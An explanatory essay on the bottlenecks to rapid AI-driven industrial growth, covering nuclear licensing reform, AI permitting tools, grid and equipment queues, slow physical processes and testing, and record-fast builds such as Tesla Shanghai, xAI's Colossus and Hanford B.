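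One of those proposals is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, described by Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, which was still a proposal in July. Some changes are already final:

- A new licensing route, called Part 53, is open to any type of reactor. The older rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to apply for exemptions from requirements that didn't fit (NRC).
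- Developers can reuse safety analysis and test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments have already authorised as demonstrations.
- Hearings on objections to a licence now have deadlines of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on how complex the case is. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that these apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026.

Under the hearing rule, a hearing will begin soon after the NRC accepts an objection and run alongside the staff's technical review. Hearings used to wait until that review was finished, and often took years. The NRC's general counsel expects them to finish no later than the review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). If he is right, hearings will stop adding time, without anyone having to argue or decide faster.

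The NRC may struggle to meet its new deadlines because it is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, and that one commissioner told Congress the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. AI could do some of their paperwork, but it is less clear who would check its conclusions if the experienced reviewers have left. Critics of the data rule, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, worry that it could weaken independent oversight. The NRC says it will still review each application independently and that the safety requirements haven't changed.

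Even if the NRC meets every deadline, a reactor's lead time will fall only slightly. Cutting a review from 27 months to 18 would shorten the whole project by about 10% if construction then took five years, which is about China's pace.

### What AI has done for permits so far

The largest public effort is PermitAI, a set of tools for federal reviewers built by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The laboratory first compiled more than 120,000 old review documents into a searchable collection, which Zapatka and Landau also used. PermitAI's tools search these documents, sort public comments and draft parts of new statements.

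Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* reports these savings:

| Task | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Finding information in earlier reviews | About 50% |
| Sorting and summarising public comments | 94% on average |
| Drafting sections of an impact statement | Up to about 15% |

The laboratory is reporting on its own product and is looking for commercial partners to develop it further. The comment tool has been used in the real world more than ten times. The 94% covers only processing comments, and agency staff still have to decide how to respond.

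The 15% drafting figure has the most detailed test behind it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and OpenAI built a benchmark of 102 drafting tasks from published impact statements and used it to test AI agents originally designed for writing code. Nineteen experts judged that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection. The researcher who led the work said the systems still need human oversight, according to the laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). The 15% is the experts' estimate of what agents could do, and no agency has yet reported finishing a whole review faster because of them. Newer models would probably do better.

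If drafting takes up a third of a 26-month review, and nothing else happens during that time, a 15% cut in drafting time shortens the review by about 1.3 months. If AI made drafting instantaneous, the review would still take more than 17 months because of surveys, consultation, notice periods, and time when the file is waiting for someone to work on it.

AI could also add to agencies' work. Opponents can use the same tools to write longer comments and find more gaps to sue over, and an agency that receives ten times as many comments will need AI just to keep up. But if agencies use the tools to find those gaps before publishing their statements, they might prevent some lawsuits, which could save more time than faster drafting.

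### What other reforms have achieved

Congress set the two-year limit on impact statements in 2023, along with a length limit of 150 pages, or 300 for very complex projects. The median length of energy-related statements then fell from 260 pages to 212, not counting appendices, but 35% are still over 300. Review times were already falling before 2023, and many recent statements began under the old rules, so it is too early to credit the new deadline with speeding up reviews.

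Agencies can also study a region or type of project in advance, then write a shorter statement for each site that builds on that study. Zapatka and Landau found that these follow-up statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The samples are small, and the figure for follow-ups excludes the time spent on the first study. But agencies can do that study before any developer has chosen a site, in which case it doesn't delay the project. Only about 12% of the longer reviews for low-carbon energy were advance studies or follow-ups to them.

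The current administration's push for fossil fuels has had uneven results, as the title of E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint* suggests. Federal energy regulators now approve natural gas projects much sooner after their staff finish the environmental documents. One supporter of the reforms gives the example of salmon, which two agencies often review separately because the fish live in both rivers and the sea. Combining the reviews saved one project eight months. He expects the time from application to federal approval to fall by 20 to 40% within a year and a half.

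The European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 limits permitting to 27 months for new mines designated as strategic, and 15 months for processing plants. The EU chose its first 47 strategic projects in March 2025, so there has been little time to see whether governments keep to these limits. Manalo notes that many major mining countries have introduced reforms in the last three or four years, but he warns against expecting too much, because local communities and Indigenous groups still have a decisive role in approvals.

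Canada and Germany have strict environmental standards, but according to CSIS, both have approved even their largest infrastructure projects within two years. This suggests that strict standards don't have to cause long waits for permits.

### Waiting for the grid

A new power plant or large factory needs permission to connect to the electricity grid. The grid operator has to study whether the connection would overload lines or make the system unstable and, if so, which lines and substations need upgrades. Applications wait in a queue for this study.

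Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its connection request to operation, up from less than two years for projects completed in 2008. These figures include construction, which takes about two years for a solar farm, so perhaps three of the five years were spent waiting.

Part of the grid connection queue results from how the application process works. Applying costs little compared with building, so developers often request connections at several sites and build at only one. When they drop the others, the grid operator may have to redo its studies for the projects behind them. AI could make these studies much faster, and higher application fees would discourage speculative requests.

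Grid upgrades are harder to speed up. A new transmission line needs its own permits and the consent of many landowners, and a new substation needs transformers, which also have a waiting list. A project can therefore be near the front of the grid queue and still wait for equipment that the grid company ordered late.

In August 2026 Texas paused approvals of grid connections for data centres, although the state has a reputation for letting developers build quickly. Owners of large data centres can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by building their own power supply, but if they choose gas they have to wait for turbines.

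### Waiting for equipment

A large transformer takes about three months to make, but a customer who orders one now waits about thirty. The other 27 months are mostly spent in a queue. Gas turbines have an even longer queue, and chipmakers have to reserve the most advanced lithography machines well in advance because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them.

These waits would shrink if manufacturers expanded, but they have several reasons to be slow about it.

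The parts for this equipment are hard to make. The blades in the hottest section of a gas turbine work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. Foundries cast them with tiny cooling channels, often as a single crystal, and few foundries can do it. A turbine maker that doubles its assembly hall gains nothing unless the foundries expand too. Transformers need a special grade of steel from a small number of mills. A lithography machine for the most advanced chips depends on thousands of specialised parts, and VerWey notes that shipping one takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

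Skilled workers are also scarce. People still wind the coils of large transformers partly by hand, and training a new winder takes a long time. Under full automation, robots could remove this limit, but they would first have to learn work that few people know how to do.

The third reason is fear of a bust. US developers ordered a huge number of gas turbines around 2000, then demand collapsed and left manufacturers with idle factories. A company that remembers this will prefer a long order book to a new plant that may open just as the boom ends. Customers can reduce the risk by paying in advance, and governments can reduce it by guaranteeing orders. In an industrial explosion the fear might fade by itself, because a possible bust five years away would matter much less if a new factory could earn back its cost in a year.

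Adding factory capacity mostly helps customers who order later. Suppose a transformer maker has a 27-month backlog, takes three months to build a transformer, and starts a second factory today that will double its output in two years. Without the second factory, a customer who orders today would wait 30 months. With it, the customer waits 28.5 months, because the first factory completes 24 months of the backlog before the second opens, and the two then finish the other three months of work in six weeks. If new orders keep coming in at the rate the first factory can fill them, someone who orders when the second factory opens would wait about 16.5 months.

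In an industrial explosion, orders would rise much faster than that, and the queue would persist until the makers of turbines and transformers grew as fast as their customers. Some growth models leave out queues and count only the time it takes to make the equipment. That is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for several years and has already expanded capacity at its bottlenecks, but it is too optimistic for the first few years of fast growth.

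A buyer with enough money can also pay someone else to give up a place in the queue. This helps a company or country in a race, but it doesn't give the world more turbines.

### Can builders go somewhere else?

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the deployment of robots, but he doubts it could stop an industrial explosion, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its hosts very rich. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the US held back and China didn't, China would end up with a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would work only if every other country also held back, and he expects that one of them would eventually allow the robots.

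Chipmakers already choose sites for speed to some extent. GlobalFoundries chose to expand in Singapore, which prepares sites for fabs in advance, instead of at its factory in New York. Intel's representatives said that without the flexible air permit in Oregon, the company would probably have moved the investment, perhaps to Ireland or Israel. Companies have a reason to say such things to regulators, though, and speed isn't all they care about, since TSMC is building in Arizona even though it builds faster in Taiwan.

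Mines are different because they have to be built where the ore is. Ecuador's government approved the Loma Larga mine, but local protests made it reverse the decision. This is a hard case for Binder's argument because it shows that local opposition can stop a project even when the country wants the profits.

Manalo's evidence that local opposition can delay or stop a particular mine is compatible with Binder's claim that nobody can block every site in the world for long. Copper and nickel occur in many countries, so a company that meets opposition at one deposit can look for another, though it may have to start the exploration and studies again. Opposition would then slow the growth of metal supply and shift it towards countries where residents have less power to object. Those could be authoritarian countries, and the race between states that Binder describes would also give governments a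 reason to override their own citizens.

Moving a project to a country with faster permitting does little to shorten the wait for equipment. Turbines, transformers and lithography machines come from a few suppliers that sell worldwide, so a country that approves a power plant in a week has to wait for a turbine from the same suppliers as a country that takes two years. Countries that approve projects quickly would gain most where equipment is plentiful, as with solar panels and batteries, or where they make it themselves.

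## Which physical processes and tests cannot be hurried?

Some steps would take time even if every permit, part and drawing arrived when needed. Concrete has to harden, and engineers have to keep samples of a new alloy hot for a long time to learn whether it will last ten years. Most physical processes in a building project take days or weeks, which is short compared with the lead time of a mine or reactor, but tests of new technology can take years.

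### Physical floors and faster alternatives

The times below are typical of current practice, and several are well above the physical floor.

| Process | Usual time | Why it takes time | Faster alternative | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete gaining strength | 28 days to the specified strength | Cement reacts slowly with water | Precast parts, heated curing, faster mixes | Transport, cranes and joints, or more cracking |
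| Curing a refractory (the heat-resistant lining of a furnace) | Days to two weeks | Trapped water turns to steam and can burst the lining | Pre-fired bricks, pre-dried blocks | More joints that can leak |
| Sinking a deep shaft | Two to six years or more | Few machines fit at the bottom | Boring machines, a sloping tunnel, several shafts | Much more equipment or digging |
| Heap leaching (dripping acid through piled ore to dissolve the metal) | Months, or over a year for some copper ores | Liquid soaks slowly into the rock | Fine grinding and stirred tanks, which take hours or days | Mills, electricity and wet waste |
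| Heat treatment of large forgings | Up to about two weeks | Heat and gas move slowly through thick steel | Vacuum treatment of the molten steel, thinner parts | Vacuum equipment, more welds |
| Passage of an advanced wafer through a fab | 90 to 120 days | Hundreds of steps, with waits between them | Spare tools, priority for urgent wafers | Idle tools, delays to other wafers |
| Conditioning a catalyst in a chemical plant | Several days | The reaction that activates it gives off heat or water that can damage it | Catalyst that the supplier has already activated | Higher price, careful storage |

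Engineers usually specify concrete's strength at 28 days, but this is a convention, not a minimum wait. An ordinary mix reaches about two-thirds of that strength in a week, and crews can carry on as soon as it can bear the next load. With rapid-setting cement, they can repair a runway overnight. Thick foundations are harder to speed up because the reaction between cement and water gives off heat, and if the middle gets much hotter than the surface, the concrete cracks. Precast parts avoid some of the wait because a factory can make them while crews are still digging.

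Meta's *AI for American-Produced Cement and Concrete* (2026) reports that a concrete mix designed with the company's AI software reached full structural strength 43% faster than the original mix when used in part of a data centre in Minnesota. If that means 43% less time, a 28-day wait would fall to about 16 days. If it means a 43% higher rate, the wait would fall to about 20 days. According to ENR's *Amrize, Meta Partner on Low-Carbon Concrete for Minnesota Data Center*, Meta said the faster mix allowed server racks to be installed earlier. Amrize's *Concrete, Now with AI* says the new mix costs about the same as the original, though Amrize sells the product.

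The minimum time for heat-treating steel is harder to reduce. NRC staff explain why in a background paper on hydrogen flaking, a kind of internal cracking. Molten steel can hold far more dissolved hydrogen than cold steel. As a forging cools, the hydrogen collects as gas at tiny flaws and can crack the steel, often 2 to 20 days after forging. Keeping the forging hot lets the hydrogen escape, but halving the amount at the centre of a forging with a radius of 90 cm takes almost 300 hours at 700 °C.

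The time hydrogen takes to diffuse out of steel grows with the square of the distance it has to travel, so a forging with half the radius would need only about 75 hours. The same rule explains why grinding ore speeds up leaching. By the late 1960s, steelmakers were routinely shortening the wait by exposing molten steel to a vacuum, which removes most of the hydrogen before the steel sets. Some alloys still need slow cooling or a long heat treatment, because vacuum treatment can't easily get the hydrogen below the level at which they crack.

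Sinking a shaft takes far longer than the other processes, and its minimum time is harder to estimate. In a conventional shaft, crews drill, blast, clear the fumes, lift out the rock and line the walls, then start again a few metres down. Good crews can advance two or three metres a day. At three metres a day, Mingomba's 1,700-metre shaft would take about 19 months, compared with five years at Resolution's pace. Sinking several shafts at once doesn't reach the ore any sooner, but it lets crews open up the mine faster once they get there.

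### Wafers spend much of their time waiting

Processing a wafer seems to have a physical minimum time, because every advanced fab takes months to do it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer, or pattern printed on the wafer. A chip with 80 layers would therefore take 80 to 120 days. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about three months for TSMC's N5 generation of chips and longer for the next one, N3. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*, TSMC planned to start mass production of N3 in the second half of 2022, but Wei told investors to expect revenue only in early 2023 because the wafers took that long to finish.

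Much of this time is queueing. Fabs usually move wafers in batches, so the first wafer through a tool has to wait for the rest, and the whole batch then waits for the next tool. Chipmakers accept the waits because tools are expensive and they want to keep them busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and processing times, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average processing time, where u is the share of time the tool is busy. At 90% the wait is nine times the processing time, and at 75% three times. Real fabs schedule their work better than this, but they still need spare tools to shorten the waits, and tools make up most of the cost of a fab.

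Rapidus, a Japanese startup, intends to process every wafer individually. Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, reports that the company promises to finish wafers in 50 days, compared with the industry's typical 120, and urgent orders in 15. If it can meet the 15-day promise, at least seven-eighths of the usual time is waiting that a chipmaker could avoid by accepting some drawbacks. But Rapidus hasn't started mass production, and urgent wafers are fast partly because they are processed ahead of others.

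More intelligence could improve the scheduling, but the number of steps keeps growing. Robert Leachman, a Berkeley professor quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, said that chips had become more complex faster than the tools had become more productive. Fabs were better run than before but still took much longer to make a chip.

### Why tests take years

Commissioning a finished plant takes weeks or months. A new material or design also needs aging tests, and the relevant damage may take decades to build up in service.

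| Test | Why it takes long | How engineers shorten it | How the shortcut can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue (cracking under repeated loads) | A billion loads take three years at ten a second | At 20,000 loads a second it takes 14 hours | Fast loading heats the sample and leaves little time for corrosion |
| Creep (slow stretching under heat and load) | Designers of power plants want to know the strength after 100,000 hours, over 11 years | Hotter or more heavily loaded samples | A different kind of damage may dominate |
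| Corrosion | Some attacks start only after years of exposure | Stronger chemicals or higher temperatures | A protective layer that forms in normal use may not form |
| Irradiation | Neutrons make reactor steel brittle over decades | A test reactor that delivers the dose faster | Atoms have less time to move back into place between hits |

Chemical processes usually need a pilot plant, a small version that runs for months or years before anyone builds the full-sized one. Impurities that recycle through the plant can take that long to build up. A reaction that stayed cool in a small tank can also overheat in a large one. A tank that is ten times as wide, tall and deep holds a thousand times as much material but has only a hundred times as much wall, so each square metre of wall has to carry away ten times as much heat.

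Chipmaking requires more rounds of testing than mines or power plants. Engineers adjust a process step, send wafers through, measure how many chips work and adjust again. If each round waits for finished wafers, engineers can complete three rounds a year when a wafer takes 120 days to get through the fab, seven when it takes 50 days and 24 when it takes 15. According to SemiAnalysis, risk production, an early stage in which a chipmaker runs a new process before it is fully proven, generally starts about a year before high-volume production. If each wafer takes three months, that year allows only four full rounds. Engineers can learn faster by overlapping experiments, measuring wafers partway through, and running short sequences of steps on test wafers that never become chips. These methods find many faults early, but some faults appear only in complete chips.

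### How to learn the same thing sooner

Accelerated ageing relies on the fact that most chemical reactions run faster when hot. A common formula for the speed-up is

exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ is the working temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up the reaction. Suppose a chip works at 55 °C and engineers test it at 125 °C. With an E of 0.7 electronvolts, the speed-up is about 78, so a test of 1,000 hours stands in for nearly nine years of use. With an E of 0.5, the speed-up is about 22, and the same test covers only two and a half years. Engineers have to know which reaction will eventually cause the failure before they can say what the test has shown. Some high-chromium steels for power stations did well in shorter creep tests, then weakened sooner than engineers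 had extrapolated, because new crystals slowly formed in the metal.

Engineers can also run trials in parallel. Testing 100 concrete recipes one after another, at 28 days each, would take almost eight years. Testing them in five batches of 20 takes 140 days, and each batch can build on the results of the one before. Meta's software chooses recipes much as KoBold chooses drill holes, updating its predictions after each test. Work on the data centre mix still involved lab tests of more than 100 recipes, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Garg's AI-optimized concrete in datacenter construction collaboration wins Project of the Year*.

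Meta says the software does not change lab validation, field trials, engineering sign-off or code compliance. It also warns that the software's strength predictions are based on laboratory samples and may be wrong on a building site, where the weather, the gravel and the mixing vary.

Simulation can replace some trials. It works best where engineers know the physics and can measure the inputs, as with the load on a beam. It is weaker where failure starts at a small defect, because the locations of the defects are unknown.

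### Where extrapolation fails

A fatigue test misled the designers of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, each within 1,300 pressurised flights. The company had earlier pressurised a test section of the cabin about 18,000 times before it cracked, which seemed to leave a wide margin. But before those cycles, engineers had put the same section under much higher pressure to check its strength. This stretched the metal around the window corners, where cracks start, and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft in service. Investigators found the cause by putting a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raising and lowering the cabin pressure until the cabin failed.

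De Havilland had tested the part for far longer than it needed to last, so a longer test wouldn't have helped. The company needed to test a full-sized aircraft with the same history as the ones in service.

Familiar parts can also fail when conditions change. Steelmakers had known since the 1920s that hydrogen causes flaking in steel. According to the NRC staff, the problem grew in the 1950s, when power stations began running forged turbine rotors at higher temperatures and pressures and had several costly failures.

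Old safety limits on hydrogen can be unreliable for modern steel, which contains far fewer impurities. Hydrogen gathers at these impurities, so when there are fewer of them, more collects at each one. The NRC staff warn that very clean steel can therefore crack at a lower hydrogen level than older steel.

### Could a superintelligence learn more from each test?

In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* with a commenter, Davidson guessed that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much as people do from each experiment and each unit produced. He treats this as a one-off gain. Costs usually fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Under his assumption, a superintelligence would immediately reach the costs that people would reach after ten times as much production, and costs would then keep falling at the usual rate per doubling. Growth that would otherwise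 require 100 billion robots would require 10 billion.

The commenter expected a higher ratio. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt because they understand the forces, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. A better learner's advantage might therefore grow as technology advanced. Davidson agreed that new ways of organising research might raise the ratio to thousands to one, but was unsure whether the increase would be one large jump or more gradual.

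Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they argue that new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, and that the burden these experiments place on society firmly limits how fast anyone can learn from them. Their main example is self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers had to improve them on real roads. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, needed only three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan said more generally that AI has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing.

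In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discuss whether skills that AI learns in games and simulations will carry over to messy real tasks. Narayanan accepts that if they did, or if developers could build truly convincing simulations, it would be strong evidence against a speed limit. Cotra worries that AI companies might get that far using only simulations and their own offices, leaving the rest of the world with little warning.

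Only part of this argument applies to factories, because much of it is about how AI itself improves. The risk of harming people does little to limit experiments in a fab, where a failed wafer hurts nobody, but it matters a great deal for reactors, dams and aircraft. Self-driving cars are also weak evidence about how fast a superintelligence could work, because human engineers and much less capable software set the pace of their development. But Davidson's tenfold figure is a guess unsupported by measurement.

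Davidson focuses on how much each experiment teaches, but much of the delay comes from how long each one lasts. Suppose a new chip process needs 20 successive rounds of wafers at 90 days each, or about five years in total. A learner that got ten times as much from each round would need only two rounds, which would take six months, or one month at Rapidus's 15 days a wafer. Learning more from each experiment would not shorten a ten-year creep test. To replace it with a shorter one, the superintelligence would have to find an early sign that reliably predicted the later damage, and someone would have to check that prediction against steel that had aged for ten years. Old power stations could provide some of that steel, but not for a new alloy.

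### Copying a proven design

A builder who copies a plant that already works can skip most of these tests. The first plant has shown that the materials last and the process scales up, so the copy needs only inspection and commissioning. Intel long did this in its fabs, reproducing a working process down to small details of the equipment.

Intel also shows how badly an untried process can go. According to SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries*, it lost a three-year lead over its competitors with its 10nm generation of chips, partly because it switched to cobalt wiring even though its supplier, Applied Materials, had warned that the tools weren't ready. Intel also failed to adopt extreme ultraviolet lithography, a new way of printing very fine patterns, which contributed to the loss. Always waiting for more tests wouldn't have saved the company, since it adopted one new technology too early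 and was too late on another.

Copies of an existing design are rarely exact. Meta notes that a concrete mix that works perfectly with one cement may fail entirely with another, so even a standard foundation needs new tests when the supplier changes. An automated economy would also use new robots to build old designs. Although the steel and concrete would be familiar, nobody would have years of records on how well the robots weld.

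Testing would slow an industrial explosion least while growth came from building more of existing designs, such as solar panels, power lines and machine tools, and more if growth depended on new alloys, new reactors or new generations of chips. Fast growth might ease part of the problem, because owners who expect to replace a machine within three years don't need to know how it will behave after thirty. That could work for a robot arm or a conveyor, but a reactor vessel or a dam would still have to last for decades.

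## What do the fastest industrial builds on record show?

Builders have finished some large plants in a fraction of the usual time, and forecasters use these cases to judge how much faster construction could become. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder takes Tesla's Shanghai car factory as current best practice because it was built in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months.

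How impressive a record is depends on when the clock started and stopped. The table below gives this for six fast builds.

| Build | Size | Record time | What the time covers | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla car factory, Shanghai, 2019 | About $2 billion; 150,000 to 250,000 cars a year planned | 168 working days | Permits to electricity connection | 1 to 2 years |
| Tesla battery factory, Shanghai, 2024–25 | About 40 GWh of batteries a year planned | 9 months | Start of construction to first product | 1 to 2 years |
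| Colossus 1 data centre, Memphis, 2024 | 100,000 AI chips | 122 days | Groundbreaking to first training run | 24 months |
| Colossus 2 data centre, Memphis, 2025 | First 200 MW of a site that now exceeds 1 GW | 6 months | Start of development to 200 MW | About 15 months |
| Tianwan 6 reactor, China, 2021 | About 1,100 MW of electricity | 56 months | First concrete to grid connection | 88 months |
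| Hanford B reactor, US, 1943–44 | 250 MW of heat, no electricity | 11 months | Groundbreaking to fuel loading | None, first of its kind |

The usual times for the data centres are less reliable than the others. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which built both, says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it "was told" Colossus 1 would take 24 months, but doesn't say by whom. The 15 months is SemiAnalysis's figure for comparable sites, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The reactor figures are World Nuclear Association data in Statista's *Construction time for new nuclear reactors connected to the grid worldwide*, and the 88 months is the median for 2021.

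### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla signed the agreement for its Shanghai car factory in July 2018 and acquired the land that year (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*). The public consultation on the factory's environmental impact opened in October and was due to last only ten working days, and the city's construction permit allowed work to begin after 29 December (Wikipedia, *Gigafactory Shanghai*). Preparatory work on the site had already started in December (The B1M, a construction news outlet).

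The 168 working days reported for Tesla's Shanghai factory come from China's state news agency, as quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. Bloomberg Businessweek calls this about six months, but at five working days a week it is nearly eight. More than nine months passed between the permit and October 2019, when the grid company opened the first power line to the plant. Binder gives the figure as 168 days, omitting "working", so his best-practice build time is at least two months too short.

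The factory also had no cars to sell at that point. Tesla handed over the first 15, to its own employees, on 30 December 2019 (Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019)), almost a year after groundbreaking and about a year and a half after it signed the agreement. To start sooner, Tesla planned to assemble cars from kits at first, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce. InsideEVs (2020) reported that it bought its battery cells from suppliers such as Panasonic.

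Tesla's build, measured to the first cars, took about as long as the ten to twelve months that Denain and Rivière give for a typical new factory in China. Tesla's factory was probably larger than most, and a Morningstar analyst called the speed of the build "quite fast, even by Chinese standards".

Tesla built its second Shanghai plant, which assembles large batteries for power grids, somewhat faster. Construction started in May 2024, and the plant made its first product nine months later, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. Tesla already made the same product in California and knew the local authorities.

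### xAI in Memphis

xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia built Colossus 1 in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024). Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, write that xAI erected the cluster from scratch. But the building was already there, because xAI had moved into an empty Electrolux appliance factory.

xAI's record is less extreme than a comparison with 24 months suggests, because the company started with an existing building. Epoch AI, which dates data centres from satellite images and permits, assumes by default that it takes 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the interior, install the racks, connect the network and begin operation. xAI took 122 days, 28 fewer, even though it installed an unusually large number of chips and first had to convert the building.

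Power would normally have taken much longer. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computer clusters, writes that Colossus 1 got a significant amount of its electricity from portable gas generators on the site. He adds that local air pollution had exceeded federal limits for three years in a row before 2024, so the generators that sped up the build also added to pollution that neighbours already faced.

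It is unclear exactly when the 122 days began. Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that the cluster had come online that weekend, which puts the start in early May, and xAI also says it broke ground in May. But Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had chosen the site only in June, perhaps because the choice became public then. xAI then took 92 days to double the cluster to 200,000 chips. The two periods add up to 214 days, but xAI counts 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, so about two months fall outside both periods.

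With Colossus 2, xAI tried to repeat its record on a larger scale. The site also used existing buildings and has its own gas plant, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. xAI projected that it would reach 1 GW in 12 months, the fastest of the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The others took up to 3.6 years.

Later data suggest that Colossus 2 missed this target. Epoch AI's record of the site begins in late February 2025, with no computers running. In April 2026 the site had computing power equal to 560,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the site's present ratio of power to computing, its chips would have needed about 470 MW, or about 660 MW with the 40% that Epoch AI usually adds for cooling and other overheads. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the chips alone could draw 946 MW by early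 November 2026, which would put the whole site above 1 GW. Colossus 2 therefore probably took 13 to 20 months to reach 1 GW, which is still very fast.

The claim that it reached 200 MW in six months is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, which show no computing in early September 2025 and the first 280,000 H100 equivalents in mid-October. The 200 MW may refer to power or cooling that was ready before the chips were running.

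### Reactors in China and at Hanford

The 56 months for Tianwan 6 don't include design, licensing or digging the foundations. It was the sixth reactor at its site, where roads, cooling water and grid lines were already in place. Zhangzhou 1, the fastest-built reactor to join the grid in 2024, took 61 months, according to *Nuclear Plants Improve Performance*, a newsletter from Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom. The second reactor there took 62, so repeating the design at the same site didn't speed up construction.

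Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was built faster than any other large power reactor, including those in China. It went from first concrete to the grid in about 39 months in the 1990s, with crews lifting big prefabricated sections into place by crane.

Hanford B, in Washington state, was the first full-scale nuclear reactor. The US government built it to make plutonium for atomic bombs, after clearing the residents from the land in 1943. The US Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) counts 11 months from October 1943 to September 1944, when crews loaded the fuel. Work on the cooling system began in August 1943, according to OSTI's *100 Area*, a history from the department's scientific information office. The National Park Service's *B Reactor* (2023) gives 7 June 1943 as the start of construction, which would make it nearly 16 months to start-up.

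The reactor shut itself down within a day of starting because xenon, a product of the nuclear reaction, absorbed too many neutrons. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had installed about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling them solved the problem. The first plutonium left the site in February 1945, 16 months after groundbreaking.

Hanford B is weak evidence of how fast anyone could build a nuclear power station. It had no turbines or generators, and its heat went into the river (Davis, 2014, *Seven Decades Past, A New Dawn*). It also didn't need an independent regulator's approval, and no regulator today would accept its design.

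### What the fast builds have in common

Most of the builders were repeating earlier work. Tesla already made both its cars and its grid batteries in California, and China builds reactors in identical pairs. *China's Impressive Rate of Nuclear Construction*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, contrasts these pairs with two experimental gas-cooled reactors at Shidaowan. Those took 11 years, the longest of any Chinese reactor project, including more than two years of testing after they first started up.

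Hanford B was built quickly even though there was no earlier plant to copy. DuPont saved time by overlapping steps that engineers normally do one after another. It released the reactor's basic drawings on 4 October 1943, a month before the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started up. A surprise at the pilot reactor could have forced DuPont to tear out finished work. The wartime government was willing to pay for that risk, and for the spare fuel channels that later rescued the project. DuPont was building two nearly identical reactors at the same time, so the government had all three by early February 1945, about 16 months after the first groundbreaking.

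Overlapping stages also helped Tesla and xAI. Tesla could assemble kits before it could make every part itself, and xAI trained models on its first 100,000 chips before the rest arrived.

Crews in Shanghai and Memphis reportedly worked day and night. Crews at TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto did too, but the fab still took 32 months to reach mass production, because continuous work shortens only the steps limited by labour.

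Suppliers and governments also gave some of these projects special treatment. Nvidia supplied the chips for Colossus 1 and was also a partner in building it. The US Army backed Hanford. In Shanghai, state-owned banks lent Tesla money, and the government exempted its cars from a 10% sales tax that foreign companies usually had to pay. The Breakthrough Institute attributes China's reactor speed partly to easy access to capital and a domestic supply of heavy forgings.

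### Can a record become an average?

Fast construction can become normal in a country and then be lost, as happened with reactors in France. In the 1980s EDF built dozens of reactors in about six years each, but its latest took 16 years, according to Semafor's *Nuclear power gathers pace globally* (2026). The company is now turning to China to relearn how to build quickly. Nearly every Chinese reactor that has entered service since 2010 took seven years or less. Builders in both countries became fast by working through a long series of projects, which is a better model for an industrial explosion than a single all-out project.

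Other advantages are scarce, so they are hard to extend to more projects. Few cities have an empty factory of the right size near a large power station. Chinese planners started with the easiest reactor sites, on the coast, where barges can deliver heavy parts and seawater can cool the plant, so later projects will have to use worse sites.

Not every project can be at the front of a supplier's queue. Suppose 30 customers are waiting for turbines and the manufacturer delivers one a month. If the last customer moves to the front, it waits one month instead of 30, but the other 29 each wait a month longer. Its gain of 29 months equals their combined loss. If a government lets many projects jump the queue, they will end up waiting for one another.

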